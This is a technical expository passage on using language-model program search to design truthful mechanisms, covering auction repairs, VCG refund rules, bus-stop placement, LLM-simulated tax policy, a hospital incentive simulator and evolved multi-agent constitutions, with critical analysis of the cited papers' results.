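A search that scores auctions as though every bid were honest will select a bad one. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Charging the winner her own bid would earn 2/3 on average if bidders were honest, more than the 5/12 from Myerson's optimal auction. But real bidders would bid half their values, and the seller would earn only 1/3.

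Researchers have tried three ways to enforce truthful reporting during the search: repairing every candidate with fixed code before scoring it, letting the model write only a part of the rule that cannot affect truthfulness, and testing each candidate against sample lies and penalising it if a participant gains by lying.

### Repairing an allocation rule

Liu and colleagues repair every candidate in their auction experiments. The model writes a function that takes all the bids and returns one number for each bidder and one for the seller, and the item goes to whoever has the highest number. The model can write a function under which a winner could lose by raising her bid. By Myerson's monotonicity result, no payment rule can make such an auction truthful.

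The repair charges the winner the lowest bid above which she always wins, given the other bids. Suppose that, for a certain bid by Ben, a function gives Ana the painting if she bids between 0.3 and 0.4 or at least 0.6. Her price becomes 0.6. If she bids 0.8, she wins and pays 0.6. If she bids 0.35, the function selects her as the winner, but her bid is below the price, so the painting stays unsold rather than going to Ben. The repaired auction is truthful because Ana's bid doesn't affect her price, and she gets the painting whenever she bids more than that price.

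To find the price, the program starts with a bid of 1, the highest possible, and lowers it by 0.00001 at a time until the model's function stops naming Ana as the winner. For a low price this takes almost 100,000 runs of the function, and the published code scores each candidate on 10,000 simulated auctions. The program could miss a range of losing bids narrower than one step, so the guarantee is only as precise as the step size.

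The repair can cost the seller a lot of revenue. If Ana is the only bidder and her value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average. The repaired function above earns almost as much, 0.24, because Ana pays 0.6 in 40% of cases. But suppose another function lets her win with any bid of at least 0.5 except those between 0.90 and 0.91. The repair raises her price to 0.91, and average revenue falls to 0.08.

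Because the program calculates revenue after the repair, this loss lowers the function's score. A version without the gap would score 0.25 and outcompete it. The model doesn't need to understand monotonicity for this to work, and its prompts don't include what the repair changed. Before GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the virtual value, one of the formulas it tried was v − F(v)/f(v), which never let a bid above about 0.34 win. With this repair, that auction would never sell anything, so it would score zero.

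Liu and colleagues tested the repair on a sale to two bidders with correlated values, as might happen when both bidders' values for an artwork depend on the artist's reputation. The best function DeepSeek-V3 wrote earned 0.3857 on average, the same to four digits as Myerson's auction with flattened virtual values, which he designed for bidders with independent values. RegretNet earned 0.3878, but it does not guarantee truthfulness. Either the search failed to find a way to exploit the correlation, or exploiting it would have added little revenue.

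The researchers also describe a function that sells to the higher bidder if she bids more than 0.5. They report that it earned more than a standard auction with a reserve price of 0.5, and attribute this to the repair deriving different payments from the same allocation. Their published code cannot do that, because it sets the price by checking who wins at each bid. Two functions that always choose the same winner therefore produce the same price. The function and the standard auction presumably allocated the item differently for some bids.

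A repaired auction can differ a lot from the code that a person reads. In another of the generated functions, if Ana bids a and Ben bids b, Ana's score is a(1 − |a − b|), Ben's is b(1 − |a − b|) and the seller's is |a − b|/2. Liu and colleagues describe this as a dynamic reserve price that avoids poor sales when the bids are far apart. But before the repair, if Ben bids 0.2, Ana wins with a bid of 0.5 and loses with a bid of 0.9 or 1, so after the repair she can never win against 0.2. Across all bids, the repaired auction is a second-price auction that sells only if the lower bid is above 1/3. With independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would earn about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for a plain second-price auction.

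### Letting the model write only the refunds

Sometimes there is no seller to keep the money. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara share a building with one parking space, worth €10 to Ana, €8 to Ben and €5 to Clara. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each winner the loss she causes the others. For a single item, VCG is the second-price auction, so Ana gets the space and pays €8. If nobody can keep the €8, the group loses it.

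Splitting the €8 evenly among the neighbours would reward lying. Each would get about €2.67. If Ben bid €9.90 instead of €8, he would still lose the auction, but Ana would pay more and his refund would rise to €3.30.

A refund gives a person no reason to misreport if it depends only on the other people's bids. Under a rule that Ruggiero Cavallo published in 2006, each of the three gets a third of what the payment would have been without their own bid. The payment would have been €5 without Ana and also €5 without Ben, so each of them gets €5/3. It would have been €8 without Clara, so she gets €8/3. The refunds total €6, so the group loses only €2 of the €8 payment.

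In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues let the model write only the refund function, which calculates each participant's refund using only the other participants' bids. So nobody can raise their own refund by misreporting, whatever function the model writes. But the refunds could add up to more than the payments, leaving a deficit that someone would have to cover.

Suppose the model's function gives each neighbour half of the lower of the other two bids. Ana and Ben would get €2.50 each and Clara €4, for a total of €9, which is €1 more than Ana paid. A hand-written step called waterfilling takes the excess equally from everyone, about 33 cents each. If someone's refund is too small to cover their share, the step takes the whole refund and divides the remaining excess among the others.

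Waterfilling alone would make lying profitable again, because the excess depends on everybody's bids. Clara would get €3.67 if she honestly bid €5, but the full €4 if she bid €4, because the refunds would then add up to exactly €8. For each person, the program therefore finds the largest deduction that any bid of theirs could have caused, and always subtracts that amount. Clara's largest deduction is €4/3, at a bid of €8, which leaves her with €8/3. For Ana and Ben it is €5/6, at a bid of €5, which leaves each with €5/3. In this example, the correction turns a function that refunds too much into Cavallo's rule.

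Liu and colleagues prove that this works for any function that outputs refunds of zero or more. Each person's deduction is at least as large as the one waterfilling would make at the actual bids, so the refunds never exceed the payments. The deduction is also never larger than the refund itself, so nobody pays extra.

### How the generated refund rules performed

In the experiment, four bidders competed for two identical items. Each bidder wanted one item, and values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both winners pay the third-highest bid, so the payments average 0.8 in total. Here, the rules of Cavallo (2006) and of Guo and Conitzer (2008) are the same and refund each bidder half of the lowest bid among the other three. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the new refund functions, starting from one that refunded nothing.

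| Refund rule | Average total refund | Share of average payments |
|---|---|---|
| Cavallo; Guo and Conitzer | 0.4935 | 62% |
| Search | 0.5838 | 73% |
| Search that imitates a neural network | 0.5917 | 74% |
| The neural network (RegretNet) | 0.6254 | 78% |

The search in the third row was meant to produce a readable approximation of a RegretNet that the researchers had trained beforehand, so it scored each function by how closely it matched the network's refunds. It found the established rule after 65 iterations and later tried combinations of the harmonic mean of the other bids with their minimum or median. It ended only 0.008 ahead of the ordinary search. That difference is close to the sampling error, judging by the established rule, which should average exactly 0.5 but scored 0.4935 in the test.

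The search clearly improved on the established rule, but that rule is a weaker baseline than it appears in the table. In 2010, Guo and Conitzer published work on refund rules that are optimal on average, which Liu and colleagues cite, but they do not include such a rule in the comparison. The choice of model also mattered, as Llama 3.1 70B did worse after 4,000 iterations than DeepSeek-V3 did in fewer than 1,000.

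The network still outperformed both searches. It also received only the other participants' bids, so its advantage does not come from allowing false reports. Its payouts would have exceeded the payments collected in 3.5% of 3,000 test cases, so the researchers applied waterfilling to its output as well.

Hand-written repairs can contain mistakes too. Liu and colleagues describe an optional last step that returns some of the remaining money. For each person, it calculates an equal share of the surplus under every bid they could have made. As printed, the formula then adds the largest of these shares to their refund. If the neighbours can bid between €0 and €10, this would raise their refunds from €6 to €10, although Ana paid only €8. Adding the smallest share would avoid a deficit, but in this example that share is zero. Their program presumably uses the smallest share, since they report only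 a marginal gain.

### Penalising profitable lies

LLMMech, the system for placing bus stops, lets the model write the whole rule. Thach and colleagues then test the rule on R sets of residents' positions. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance from resident i's home to the nearest stop in set j if everyone is honest, and dᵢⱼₘ the distance after that resident's m-th lie. The measured regret of resident i is

regretᵢ = (1/R) Σⱼ maxₘ max{0, dᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼₘ}.

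For each set, the formula takes the most that any of the ten sampled lies would save the resident, or zero if none helps. The resident's regret is the average of these amounts over the sets. If any resident's regret exceeds the threshold, the rule receives a penalty of 1. The street is only 1 long, so a rule that fails the test ranks behind almost any rule that passes.

The penalty is the same whether a lie saves slightly more than the threshold or half the length of the street. Halving a bad rule's regret therefore doesn't reduce the penalty unless the regret falls below the threshold. Among rules that fail, the one with the shortest distances ranks best, even though it may be the easiest to exploit. RegretNet's penalty, by contrast, grows with the amount that bidders could gain by lying. LLMMech partly compensates for its fixed penalty through the modification prompt. If a parent's score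 is 1 or more, the prompt includes a statement that the rule is not strategyproof, an explanation of the term and a request for a revision.

Measured regret is an average, so it can be small even when lying brings large gains in rare cases. In the earlier example, the resident at 0.45 could save 0.35 by lying. If he could do this in only one of 1,000 sampled sets, his measured regret would be 0.00035, and the rule would pass if the threshold were 0.0005.

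A measured regret of zero means only that none of the sampled lies helped the resident who told it. Suppose a particular resident can gain by lying in one of every 1,000 sets of positions, and only by claiming to live within a certain 5% of the street. A test on 1,000 sets will contain about one such case, and ten random lies will all miss that 5% about 60% of the time. The test therefore has about a two-in-three chance of finding no regret. A real resident who can read the rule and knows where the neighbours live doesn't have to guess at random. Thach and colleagues acknowledge that no finite sample can establish strategyproofness, even with the threshold at zero.

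The search makes this problem worse. A run tests more than 300 programs, and rules that ignore incentives can usually achieve shorter distances, so an exploitable rule that passes by luck is likely to outrank the truthful ones. Testing the final rule against many new lies would help, but it would not prove that the rule is truthful.

The threshold usually came from RegretNet's training, so the amount of lying the search tolerates depends on how well a neural network learned, and nobody has to decide how much would be acceptable in the town. With five residents, two stops and normally distributed positions, the winning rule's regret on the test data was about 18% of the average weighted distance, more than ten times RegretNet's. Either RegretNet's regret had been much higher in training than on the test data, or the evolved rule was easier to exploit on new positions than on those used in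 the search.

### What people have to prove first

The three methods differ in how much theory people must supply before the search begins.

| Method | The model writes | What is certain | What people must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Who wins | No bidder can gain by lying, within the step size | Which allocation rules can be truthful, and what price makes them so |
| Restriction | Refunds based on others' bids | No bidder can gain by lying | That VCG is truthful, and that such refunds keep it so |
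| Penalty | The whole rule | The sampled lies brought little or no gain | How to calculate a participant's gain from a lie |

A repair or a safe restriction is clearly preferable where one exists, because every rule the search returns is then truthful, even if it is poor in other ways. But the penalty works for almost any problem in which a program can simulate a lie, and it lets the search find truthful rules outside the families people already know.

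A restriction can also be too tight. For bus stops, one could limit the model to percentile rules and let it choose only the ranks of the reported locations where stops are placed. Every resulting rule would be strategyproof, but the search would exclude the rules with which LLMMech did better when there were few residents or unequal weights.

Limiting what the model may write does not ensure truthful reporting if the mechanisms it can still write may reward lying. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) has a model write hospital policies in a small language that covers only certain administrative levers. Care providers can still respond strategically to these policies, so the researchers simulate the providers' responses and score each policy on the outcome.

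For almost every problem, the program can make a crude repair by replacing a rule that breaks a requirement with a default such as never selling, which Liu and colleagues mention as an option with a score of zero. But the program must first establish that the rule breaks the requirement, and it cannot do so by trying every possible report because there are infinitely many. Switching to the default only for the reports where the rule fails does not work either, because participants might lie to trigger or avoid the switch.

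Auctions of several different items are harder because a bidder no longer faces a single threshold. *GemNet* (2024), a neural-network system, offers each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that does not depend on her own bid, then gives her the option that is best for her according to her report, so she gains nothing by lying. The main technical difficulty was making the menus compatible, so that two bidders never choose the same item. The method covers bidders who want only one item or who value a bundle at the sum of its parts. *GemNet* leaves other preferences to future work, such as those of a bidder who values a pair of shoes at more than the two shoes separately.

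A more convenient approach would be to take any almost truthful rule and remove the remaining incentive to lie. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (2020) does this for the weaker kind of truthfulness, in which honesty is best on average if everyone else is honest. If lying gains a participant at most ε, the transformation preserves welfare and reduces the seller's revenue by at most ε times the number of possible types, summed over all participants. With two bidders, 100 possible values each and an ε of 0.001, the bound is 0.2, almost half of what Myerson's auction earns in the two-bidder example. The paper also proves that no welfare-preserving transformation can guarantee a smaller loss, and that no such transformation exists in general when participants' types are interdependent.

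The paper lists as an open question whether a similar repair can make a mechanism fully strategyproof for several participants. It also lists whether an efficient repair is possible when one can only run the original mechanism on chosen reports and sample participants' types. A researcher whose mechanism is a long program written by a language model is in much the same position, unless she can work out from the code how the rule treats every possible report.

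## Scoring proposed rules in simulated economies

In the auction and bus-stop searches, a program could calculate what a participant would gain by lying, because everyone's preferences were specified. A tax schedule or a hospital payment rule is harder to score because its value depends on how many hours people work or which patients a hospital treats, and usually no formula predicts those decisions. Some researchers therefore build a simulated population, let it respond to a proposed rule and score the outcome. The result can mislead if the score measures the wrong thing or if the simulated people don't behave like real ones.

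### Taxing a hundred simulated workers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to design income taxes for up to 100 simulated workers. Each worker is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with a short biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers' skill levels follow the distribution of incomes in the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. Each worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week, and their income is their skill level multiplied by their hours.

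Another copy of the model, the planner, sets marginal tax rates (the tax on each additional dollar) for the seven US federal income brackets. All workers receive an equal share of the revenue. After each "tax year" of 128 steps, the planner can change any rate by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt lists earlier results and the best set of rates so far.

The planner's objective is social welfare, which Karten and colleagues define as

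W = Σ uᵢ / zᵢ,

where zᵢ is worker i's income before tax and uᵢ is the worker's utility, the benefit of take-home income minus the burden of the hours. Dividing by income makes a gain for someone who earns $20,000 count five times as much as the same gain for someone who earns $100,000.

The researchers chose this weight, which depends on a worker's current earnings, so the score W can rise even when a worker becomes worse off. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and has a utility of 8,000, which adds 0.2 to W. If a tax increase leads her to halve her hours, reducing her income to $20,000 and her utility to 6,000, she adds 0.3. The planner does not seem to have exploited this, since the distribution of pre-tax incomes stayed stable, but a stronger search might.

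In the main version, the language model also supplies part of the objective by judging whether each worker, given the worker's biography, would be satisfied with the taxes. In a published example, an entrepreneur is satisfied because he keeps 68% of his next dollar and his target was 65%. The simulation subtracts a fixed penalty from a dissatisfied worker's utility, and the penalty is large enough that a poor rate in one bracket can halve that utility.

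### How good the planner's taxes were

Karten and colleagues compared the planner's schedule with the US federal rates for 2024 and with a benchmark based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. According to the formula, the best marginal rate at a given income is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e).

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, relative to the average person. The number a reflects how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more, and e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly incomes respond when people keep more of what they earn. With G = 0.4 and a = 2, the best rate is about 55% if e is 0.25 and about 38% if e is 0.5. But e may change when the tax rates do, which is one reason to simulate the workers' responses instead.

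The planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US rates, and the Saez benchmark raised it by 114%. The benchmark also did better in a simpler comparison with three brackets and no dissatisfaction penalty, although the abstract reports that the planner improved on Saez solutions. Karten and colleagues could not estimate a single elasticity for seven brackets, so they built that benchmark by trying a grid of changes to the planner's own schedule and keeping the best. The first comparison therefore shows that a simple local search could raise welfare about a tenth above the planner's result.

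The 93% is also hard to interpret because of the penalty. If a worker is dissatisfied under the US rates and satisfied under the planner's, her utility can double without any rise in her income. For one worker whose results the researchers plotted, dissatisfaction at first lowered her utility by about 30,000 units, and the final schedule removed almost all of that loss. Much of the gain may therefore reflect how well the taxes match the opinions Llama generates for a teacher or an entrepreneur.

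The planner's results also depended on its prompt and on the model. In a shorter test, it reached 85% of the highest welfare when instructed to explore new schedules and settle on the best one found, and 63% without the instruction to settle. In full-length runs, the simulation reached 90% with Llama and 98% with GPT-4o.

In another version, the workers elect a planner every tax year, after the candidates publish their reasoning and a proposed tax schedule. With three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the winner's policy. Karten and colleagues write that elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax when preferences differ, but they don't say how large the gain is.

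Voting also changes the objective, because workers vote in their own interest and W no longer determines which schedule wins. One candidate, playing a company founder, proposed a schedule that would protect its profits "while sounding fair to the median voter".

### Five ways for a hospital to respond

Medi-Sim, the simulator in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, represents doctors and billing staff with hand-written formulas instead of language models. In each period, patients arrive and billing staff assign each one to a diagnosis group, which determines the payment. Care teams then decide whom to treat. At the end of the period, the simulator pays the hospital, scores the teams and divides a bonus among them.

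Providers can respond to the hospital's rules through five channels. They can bill patients as sicker than they are (up-coding), prefer easy patients (selection), make expensive patients wait (delay), or put more or less work into each treatment (effort). The fifth channel, triage, covers the immediate decisions to accept, postpone or reject a patient and to request a bed.

Each team's utility is

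α(revenue − cost) + β(health) + bonus − penalty for overload,

with a fixed weight on the bonus. The researchers varied α and β from 0 to 1 and ran each combination 30 times for 200 periods. The table shows four of the 121 combinations.

| Incentives | α | β | Up-coding | Complex patients rejected | Easy patients rejected | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0 | 1.4% | 54.2% | 30.1% | 23 |
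| Profit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 22.6% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 5,452 |
| Quality | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.8% | 15 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0% | 15.7% | 0.2% | 3,487 |

Strong quality incentives nearly bankrupt the hospital, because teams keep adding effort even when it barely improves health. Under the balanced setting, teams deliberately postpone 29% of complex patients and 1% of easy ones, though the setting otherwise looks like a reasonable compromise.

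Audits had a similar side effect. In the balanced setting, up-coding fell from 63.6% without audits to 0.1% with the most frequent ones, but teams selected more easy patients. According to the paper's abstract, preventing up-coding more than doubled this selection. Teams that could no longer inflate the payment for a patient could still profit by choosing patients who cost less to treat. A hospital board that checked only billing accuracy would miss this change.

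### A performance score that rewarded worse care

Medi-Sim's default performance score for a team is

health − 0.5(waiting) − 0.5(rejections) − 0.3(cost).

In the balanced setting, teams with higher scores tended to produce worse true health for their patients (a correlation of −0.66), even though health has the largest weight in the score.

The units probably explain much of this. Across all 121 combinations of incentives, average health ranged only from 0.95 to 1.02, while average cost ranged from 8.2 to 16.4. If the score uses the same units, a team gains 0.3 points by cutting its average cost by 1, but only 0.07 by raising average health from the lowest value to the highest, even though health has a weight of 1.

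Larger bonuses made the problem worse. The score was already misleading with no bonus pool, when the correlation was −0.45, and the correlation fell to −0.84 with the largest pool. The bonuses gave teams a reason to pursue the score, so this is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it.

Allocating beds by score could also send them to the wrong teams. In one test, the hospital gave its flexible beds to teams with high scores. As the number of flexible beds rose from zero to four, with the total number of beds unchanged, the average wait in the balanced setting rose from 1.88 to 2.23 periods. When the hospital instead allocated the flexible beds by fixed shares, the average wait was 1.88 periods with either zero or four flexible beds.

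### What the search found

The researchers then let a language model edit the hospital's rules in an evolutionary search that started from nine hand-written programs and ran for 200 iterations. The rules are written in a restricted language whose fields include α, β, the bonus pool and the weights in the performance score, and a person can read the whole policy line by line. The search could not change how audits work.

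The search had three separate objectives: profit, welfare, and a mixture of funds and reputation. The mixed objective also subtracted a penalty for violations such as up-coding, long waits and rejecting urgent patients. The table shows averages from simulated runs held out from the search.

| Objective | Program | Average wait | Rejected | Up-coding | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Hand-written, profit-seeking | 1.784 | 6.8% | 75.8% | 7,288 |
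| Profit | Found by search | 1.786 | 6.8% | 80.7% | 7,354 |
| Welfare | Hand-written, quality-seeking | 1.693 | 3.2% | 0% | 11 |
| Welfare | Found by search | 1.529 | 1.1% | 0% | 421 |
| Mixed | Best hand-written | 1.674 | 5.8% | 0% | 5,446 |
| Mixed | Found by search | 1.727 | 3.3% | 0% | 5,481 |

When the search optimized for profit, with no penalty for up-coding, it raised up-coding by about five percentage points and profit by less than 1%.

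The mixed program looks much better than the profit-seeking program, halving rejections, eliminating up-coding and keeping 75% of the funds. The researchers' penalty for violations seems to account for its higher score. The violation measure fell from 8.17 to 3.00, which is worth 0.31 points at the penalty's weight of 0.06, and the overall score rose by 0.30.

But the best hand-written program had no up-coding either, so the search improved on it only by reducing rejections and slightly raising funds, and it made waits slightly longer. The search also depended on good starting programs. When it started with only a neutral one, it found nothing better.

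The way the final program prevents up-coding is more troubling. The search could edit some of the formulas for provider behavior, including the one billing staff use to choose a diagnosis group. In the final program, this formula subtracts 100 points from any group that overstates a patient's complexity by more than 0.2, so the staff never choose such a group.

The program therefore meets the objective by changing the simulated staff's preferences. A real hospital can change only its staff's incentives and instructions. It could forbid them to overstate complexity, but to enforce the ban it would have to know each case's true complexity, and a hospital that knew this would have no up-coding problem. As mechanism design, the program's approach resembles scoring an auction on the assumption that bidders are honest. The researchers describe the edits as reweighting responses within a fixed class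 of behaviour, and call the 100-point penalty the program's "structural innovation".

A search could also reduce one problem while making another worse. In a longer run of 300 iterations, the program's score improved and the gap between how often teams deliberately postponed complex patients and easy ones fell from 0.33 to 0.24, but rejections rose from 2.2% to about 5%.

### Evolving a constitution

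Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved rules of conduct in plain English. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, form two teams that gather materials for building projects on a small grid. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed least. After 40 turns, the constitution's score is

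0.5(productivity) + 0.3(survival) − 0.2(conflict).

Four of the six agents are always eliminated, so the highest possible score is 0.6. The evolved constitution averaged 0.556, compared with 0.249 for instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. Both constitutions had the same survival rate and no conflict, so the whole gain came from productivity. The most useful new rule was to deposit materials immediately. Messages and other social acts made up 0.9% of agents' actions under the evolved constitution, down from 62.2%.

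A constitution that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from a single prompt scored 0.332. Kumar and colleagues conclude that writing rules in one attempt cannot match a search, and say that Claude knew the objective. But their published prompt describes the game without the scoring formula and says there is no explicit winner. The model that revised the constitutions did receive their scores, and one evolved rule tells agents to avoid conflict because this "protects score".

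These rules, like the prompts in Huh and Mohapatra's games, don't change the agents' rewards, and an agent can still avoid elimination by attacking a rival.

### Whether people would respond the same way

A rule that does well in a simulation may fail in practice because people respond differently from simulated agents. Language models can make mistakes even in games where the best choice is simple. In Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, four models bid in second-price auctions with three bidders, each with a value between $0 and $49. All four mistakenly bid below their true values, by an average of $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. Human subjects in such experiments tend to bid too much.

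Someone who used these models to predict revenue could therefore greatly underestimate it. The average price would be $24.50 with honest bids and a little over $19 if every bid were $5.30 too low. Real bidders would probably push the price above $24.50.

The models also made mistakes in deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning pupils to schools. Each pupil submits a ranking of schools and applies to the first one. Schools provisionally keep the applicants with the highest priority and reject the others, who apply to their next choice. Pupils cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, but on average the models ranked between 1% and 8% of pairs of schools in the wrong order.

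Changing the format helped a great deal. When the auction price rose step by step and bidders only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfall shrank for every model, to $0.30 for Gemma. When the models went through the school procedure by answering yes-or-no questions about one school at a time, they made no errors.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results, even though the rules and payoffs stayed the same. Explaining what happens to winners and losers cut the average shortfall in the sealed-bid auction from $2.67 to $1.13. Prompting the agents instead to consider what the other bidders expect raised it to $3.47. A search that scores rules with such agents could therefore prefer one rule to another simply because its description is clearer.

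Zhu and colleagues think these results resemble human behavior, because simpler formats also help human bidders. If so, simulated bidders might show which of two formats is easier to understand, even if they cannot predict the price. The researchers left out the strongest reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, because these might solve the problems too easily to show what makes them hard. They expect frontier models to master such auctions soon, since the answer is in textbooks.

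A model that always finds the best strategy would be a poor substitute for people who don't. The agents in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, for example, were truthful much more often than human subjects in comparable experiments. They also didn't simply follow the theory. Top trading cycles, in which participants in effect exchange their priorities, is strategyproof, but it did not always produce more honest reports than a variant of deferred acceptance that isn't strategyproof.

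Results from surveys are also mixed. The paper's literature review cites studies in which models with assigned biographies reproduced the opinions of social groups well, and others in which their answers clustered too closely around the average. In one of these studies, researchers tried to reproduce the American Community Survey with 39 models, some of which were notably inaccurate for certain racial and income groups. Karten and colleagues use the same survey to give their workers realistic incomes, but they rely on Llama to simulate how a nurse or gig worker with that income would react to a tax.

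Karten and colleagues reply that the standard theory is unrealistic too, because it assumes that everyone is perfectly rational and that a tax change in one bracket affects only people in that bracket. They present the simulation as a place to test policies long before anyone adopts them. They acknowledge that their workers' skills never change, that they relied mainly on one small model, and that the biographies only approximate how traits such as age and occupation go together in the population.

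Medi-Sim avoids the quirks of language models because its providers follow formulas that anyone can inspect. The evidence for these formulas is that the simulator reproduces the direction of nine known patterns. One is that American hospitals responded to changes in Medicare's prices by recoding patients rather than treating more of them. But the simulator's five channels come from the same health economics literature as these patterns, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The researchers have not calibrated the simulator to any real hospital or established how closely its formulas match fully strategic providers.

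The objection is weaker when language models are the real participants, as they would be if people delegated their bidding or school applications to software. Karten et al. and Zhu et al. both give this as a reason for their work. Even then, a designer would have to test a rule again whenever the participants changed models. For instance, an auction that makes up for Gemma's low bids could be a poor choice for bidders who use Claude.

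## Checking a generated rule by reading, counterexample and proof

Simulations and sampled false reports from participants test a rule only in the situations they include. If the rule is a short program, people can also read it and work out what it would do in other situations. Researchers who generate rules with language models present this as the main advantage over neural networks, whose weights nobody can read. Some published rules are short enough to test that claim.

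### What a rule for two bus stops really does

LLMMech's best truthful rule for five residents and two stops fits on half a page of Python. It puts one stop at the weighted median of the leftmost two residents and the other at the weighted median of the rightmost three. One resident has weight 5 and the others each have weight 1. A group's weighted median is the first home from the left at which the residents so far make up at least half of the group's weight.

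The code ignores proximity when it groups residents, contrary to both the model's own description of the rule and a comment in the code. If the residents live at 0, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 and 1, any sensible clustering would leave the first one alone, but the program groups her with the resident at 0.90. The model's description of the rule as combining "clustering and optimization" is more accurate about optimisation, since a weighted median does minimise the weighted walking distance within its group.

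The wording probably comes from the request for both techniques in the evolved prompt. Because the model writes its description before the code, the description is better evidence of what the program was meant to do than of what it does. A rule that actually grouped neighbours by proximity might well reward lying, because residents could change groups by misreporting where they live. A reviewer who read only the description could therefore wrongly reject this rule for rewarding lying.

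People can misread the code too. Thach and colleagues say the rule is truthful because the stops always go to the first and fourth residents from the left. This explanation is correct only if the resident with weight 5 is first or fourth.

| Place of the heavy resident, from the left | Stops at the homes of |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1st and 4th |
| 2nd | 2nd and 4th |
| 3rd | 1st and 3rd |
| 4th | 1st and 4th |
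| 5th | 1st and 5th |

The heavy resident is equally likely to be in any of the five places in the test data, so the explanation fails 60% of the time. The rule is still truthful, but for a different reason. The heavy resident always gets a stop at her door, so she has nothing to gain by lying. If at most one of the other four lives to her left, the second stop goes to the third of those four, counting from the left. Otherwise it goes to the leftmost of the four. If one of the four tells a lie that moves the second stop, the stop ends up either further from his home or beyond the heavy resident's home, where her stop is closer to him.

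### A counterexample with other weights

Thach and colleagues warn that the rule is not truthful in general, and give a counterexample with six residents. The residents live at 0, 100, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 metres along a 1,300-metre street. The first three have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1.

If everyone is honest, the left group has a total weight of 15 and reaches half of it at the second resident, so one stop goes to 100 metres. The right group has a total weight of 3 and also reaches half at its second resident, so the other stop goes to 1,200 metres. The third resident, at 1,000 metres, has to walk 200 metres.

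Suppose he claims to live at 1,110 metres. He trades places with the neighbour at 1,100 and moves into the right group with his weight of 5. He has more than half of that group's new total weight of 7, so its stop goes to 1,110 metres and he walks only 110. The left group's stop stays where it was. Any false address between 1,100 and 1,200 metres would help him.

The rule fails because a second resident is heavily weighted, not because there is a sixth. Without the resident at 100 metres, the man at 1,000 can still gain by telling the same lie. The published program sets the weights in its first line, so a town that edited this line to give someone else priority could make lying profitable without noticing.

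The search could not have found this weak point, because every sample had exactly one heavy resident. Someone with an unreadable rule could find it by trying new weights and new lies, but would have to guess which weights to try. Reading the code makes it easier to find, because the code shows that residents keep their weight when they change groups. Unreadable rules can still come with a guarantee, as in MoulinNet, whose design makes every rule it learns strategyproof.

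### Imitating a neural network in code

Readable code might also help explain an unreadable rule. Liu and colleagues ran a search for this purpose, in which a model wrote code to match the output of a trained RegretNet. The idea comes from programming by example, in which a system infers a program from sample inputs and outputs.

For the VCG refunds, imitating the network closed only about a fifth of the gap in average refunds between the ordinary search and the network. Liu and colleagues suggest that the code may still be a poor match for the network, because it made little difference whether they imitated the network's refunds before or after the hand-written repair.

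The harmonic mean, which appears in some of the later formulas, gives low bids more influence than an ordinary average does. For bids of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the harmonic mean is about 0.33 and the ordinary average is 0.4. The network's refunds might also depend mostly on the lower bids, but the researchers did not test that on the network itself.

They repeated the exercise for the sale to two bidders with correlated values. They divided the possible pairs of values into a five-by-five grid and gave each square its own probability. At iteration 95, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the function that amounts to a fixed reserve price of 0.5. It passes each bid through a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and compares the results with a score for the seller. The curve doesn't change the outcome, because it preserves the order of the bids and crosses the seller's score at a bid of exactly 0.5. Liu and colleagues say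 the function shows that the model had learned that a seller should sometimes keep the item. They also notice that the generated functions often borrow from machine learning, and suspect that a model trained on less machine-learning code might do better.

A fixed reserve price does not use the correlation. With the probabilities Liu and colleagues printed, the best price to offer the first bidder is about 0.59 if the second bids 0.3, but about 0.43 if the second bids 0.42. A truthful auction that offers the item to the higher bidder at the best price given the other's bid would earn about 0.390 on average, compared with 0.387 for a fixed reserve of 0.5. Using the correlation therefore raises revenue, but by less than 1% in this auction.

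In the researchers' test, the best imitation earned the same as the ordinary search and Myerson's auction, and slightly less than the network. The code therefore recovered a familiar auction but not the source of the network's extra revenue. That source could be the correlation, regret or both.

The similarity measure may be partly responsible. If the network's scores are 0.51 for Ana and 0.49 for Ben, a function that returns 0.49 and 0.51 is numerically very close but sells to the other bidder. Conversely, two functions can return quite different numbers and always choose the same winner.

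### Searching for a hard case

Code that explains a network has to match it for all bids that matter, but one example is enough to show that a mechanism can perform badly, and a computer can often check that example exactly. In *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (March 2026), Cai, Gupta and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for such an example.

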